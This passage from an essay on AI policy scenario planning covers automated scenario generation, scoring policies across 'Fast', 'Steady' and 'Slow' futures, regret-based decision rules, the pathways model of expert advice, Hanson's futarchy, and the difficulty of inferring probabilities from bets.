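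More recently, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, automated scenario writing. Their program generates chains of events up to a set length and keeps one scenario for each distinct outcome. It doesn't rank them by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage. Analysts enter each actor's objectives separately from the rules about what can happen. These objectives help predict what the actors will do, as Saudi Arabia's interests did in Shell's work on oil, but they don't show which outcome is good.

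The program started from relationships among six countries on 1 January 2021, with a limit of five events. It produced scenarios in which 5 of the 15 possible pairs went to war, including all three wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years. If each war involved one pair, five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2 percent of the time. But the researchers built the program after the wars had begun, so the result is less impressive than a forecast made in 2021 would be. An analyst still has to choose the factors that distinguish one future from another.

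### Choosing a policy from two tables

Once the tables are public, the team can score policies in each future. Suppose a retraining fund would help greatly in Fast, but would waste a little money in Steady and more in Slow. The jobs-first evaluator gives these scores:

| Policy | Fast | Steady | Slow | Expected value, old odds | Expected value, new odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fund | 10 | 60 | 80 | 56 | 44 |
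| Retraining fund | 40 | 58 | 75 | 59.5 | 54.2 |

The fund has the higher expected value under both forecasts, so this evaluator can support it without deciding which forecast is right. If the growth-first evaluator thinks the fund would lower the score of every future by two points, they will oppose it whatever the odds. More forecasting won't settle this dispute, so the team can stop paying for it.

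Planners who distrust the probabilities can compare regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best alternative in the same future. Without the fund, the jobs-first evaluator's largest regret is 30 points, in Fast. With it, the largest is 5, in Slow. Ram (2012) studied a method that scores options on several criteria within each scenario and then compares their regret in terms of cost. Ram found that combining scenarios with scoring seemed mainly to help collect people's judgements more efficiently and produce more robust options. Planners who use the method need to know how much accuracy they require and how they feel about risk.

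Attitudes to risk matter because planners can reasonably use several rules to choose without probabilities. A planner who wants the smallest regret, or the least bad worst outcome, would choose the fund. One who wants the policy that does best in the most futures would reject it, because it does worse in two of the three. That count depends on how the team has divided the futures, so the team also needs to justify its choice of rule.

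A policy can also depend on a convenient assumption about how people will behave. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends playing a proposal through a scenario and asking whether everyone in it is following their incentives. For example, a plan for an international AI agreement may not account for countries that would otherwise be racing and so have reasons to look for a way out. Here "optimistic" describes an assumption that critics can test without agreeing on which future is best.

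### When side effects change the goal

In this procedure, people state their values before policies are considered. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) objects to this kind of order, arguing that people can't judge a goal properly until they know what reaching it would involve.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch give the example of a government that wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, and farmers respond by growing large amounts of crops for fuel. This could raise food prices, and clearing land for the crops could release more greenhouse gases. The government would then have to add food security to its goals and might even reconsider the 2°C limit. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote Hilary Putnam's remark that changing one's values is "frequently the only way of solving a problem".

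*Cartography of policy paths* compares three models of expert advice. In the technocratic model, researchers propose both the goals and the means. In the decisionist model, politicians set the goals and researchers find the means. In the pragmatic model, researchers, politicians and the public discuss both. Edenhofer and Kowarsch develop a version of the pragmatic model in which researchers, like mapmakers, set out several policy paths, each with its goals, means and side effects, and leave the choice to democratic debate.

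Going through the six steps only once would be close to the decisionist model and would share its weakness. The team should therefore return to step 4 whenever a policy has an effect that nobody scored. For example, if a licensing scheme makes Fast less likely but leaves a few companies in control of the best AI, the catastrophe-averse evaluator may want to add a measure of concentrated power. The team should publish the new scores beside the old ones, so that readers can tell whether the evaluator has learned something or is adjusting the standard to suit a favourite policy.

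Edenhofer and Kowarsch also hold that no scientific statement is entirely free of values, but they accept that people can distinguish a statement's descriptive purpose from its normative one. Separate tables for likelihood and desirability require only that distinction. A probability may depend on a contestable choice of what to measure, but it still estimates how likely a scenario is, while a score rates how desirable it is.

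Climate researchers have built sets of scenarios that resemble such a map. Dombrowsky, Iacobuţă and colleagues (2024), in *Policy mixes for sustainable development pathways*, examine three routes to sustainable development. One relies on markets and green growth, another on people consuming less in a post-growth economy, and the third on governments managing shared resources worldwide. A reader can accept the goal and still object to a route. The names are less neutral than the descriptions, since the post-growth route is called "Resilient Communities", which sounds more appealing than "post-growth".

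### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

*Futarchy*, by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes a form of government that separates judgements of desirability from judgements of likelihood. Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, which might include income, health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Speculators would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure.

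For every proposal, a betting market would produce two estimates of welfare, one if the policy passes and one if it doesn't. Bets on the option the government doesn't choose would be called off. If the estimate is clearly higher with the policy, the policy would become law.

In the example of the three futures, the vote on the measure of welfare could decide whether a policy passes. Suppose traders believe that a tax break for data centres would move the probabilities from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If parliament had adopted the growth-first scores, they would expect welfare to rise from 56 to 68, and the tax break would pass. If it had adopted the jobs-first scores, traders with the same beliefs about AI would expect welfare to fall from 56 to 44, and the tax break would fail.

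Hanson supports his case for markets with evidence that they have predicted US elections better than opinion polls and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's own forecasts. He acknowledges some flaws, including a bias in bets on long shots when trading costs are high. The election and printer bets also paid out fairly soon, whereas traders might wait decades to learn how AI had affected national welfare. Nobody could collect on a bet that AI would cause human extinction, so a market would be a poor guide to that risk, which the catastrophe-averse evaluator cares about most.

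Hanson calls futarchy "as yet untried", and no country has adopted it since. The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against its future because he doubts that values and beliefs are easy to separate. They could mix in the definition of welfare. Hanson's longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, defines welfare mainly by outcomes but allows the definition to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. A parliament that counted a ban on some kind of AI as good in itself could decide the matter by vote and leave the market little influence. Hanson would let courts strike down some changes to the definition, which suggests that he expects disputes over it.

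A strategy team can use the same division of labour without the betting. It can let affected groups choose the measures, ask forecasters to estimate the effects, and publish the work of both.

### Limits

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. The evidence for scenario work in general is also thin. The European Environment Agency found little compelling support for the large claims about its benefits. It found only one study of effects on organisations' performance, which reported that companies using scenarios had higher profits in two British industries. This may be because more profitable companies have more time and money for scenarios.

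Choosing axes, thresholds, evaluators and measures also involves value judgements. The procedure makes these choices visible but doesn't remove them. Readers who can see that "Fast" begins at 75 percent of month-long office projects can ask what happens at 60 percent, but they can't do this with an unexplained "best case". They also can't easily notice a future that nobody thought to include.

Plain names are less engaging than vivid ones, and the procedure doesn't change that. Lempert accepts that memorable storylines can make an unfamiliar future real enough to hold a manager's attention, and "Slow: electricity runs short" will persuade few readers. A team can still write a vivid story beneath a plain name and place it after the tables. If it wants to persuade, it can also argue openly for a policy. Even so, the plain name will lose some readers whom a title like "Knife's Edge" would have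 attracted.

Publishing a scenario can change its likelihood. If a government reads that the Fast scenario has a 20 percent chance, it might pass a law that cuts the chance to 10 percent. That wouldn't mean the original estimate was wrong. Readers can see such changes in dated tables, but can't tell how much of a change came from the report and how much from other news. Forecasters may also exaggerate a danger if they know a policy decision will follow and want to influence it. Having different people forecast and evaluate reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it, because forecasters have preferences too.

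A last difficulty arises when teams try to infer probabilities from people's choices. Suppose a translator is indifferent about a bet that would win her £10 if Fast happens and lose her £10 if it doesn't. She may think Fast has a 50 percent chance. Or she may think it has a 20 percent chance but expect to lose her income in that future, so that a pound would be worth four times as much to her there. The possible gain and loss would then also balance, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. A team could not tell which explanation is right from any number of similar bets.

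Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the classic account of how to derive probabilities from choices, avoids this problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same to a person whatever happens. That assumption suits AI poorly, because AI could change what money can buy and who needs it. The procedure reduces the problem by asking people directly for probabilities and scores, but it relies on their honesty and self-knowledge. Hanson's markets don't avoid the problem, because a worker who bets on Fast as insurance against losing a job can push up its price without thinking Fast is likely. Paying forecasters for accuracy can also bring the problem back. Smaller payments wouldn't help, because the problem comes from a pound being worth more in some futures than in others. The team would do better to find forecasters whose own fortunes depend little on how AI develops, though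 few AI experts fit that description.
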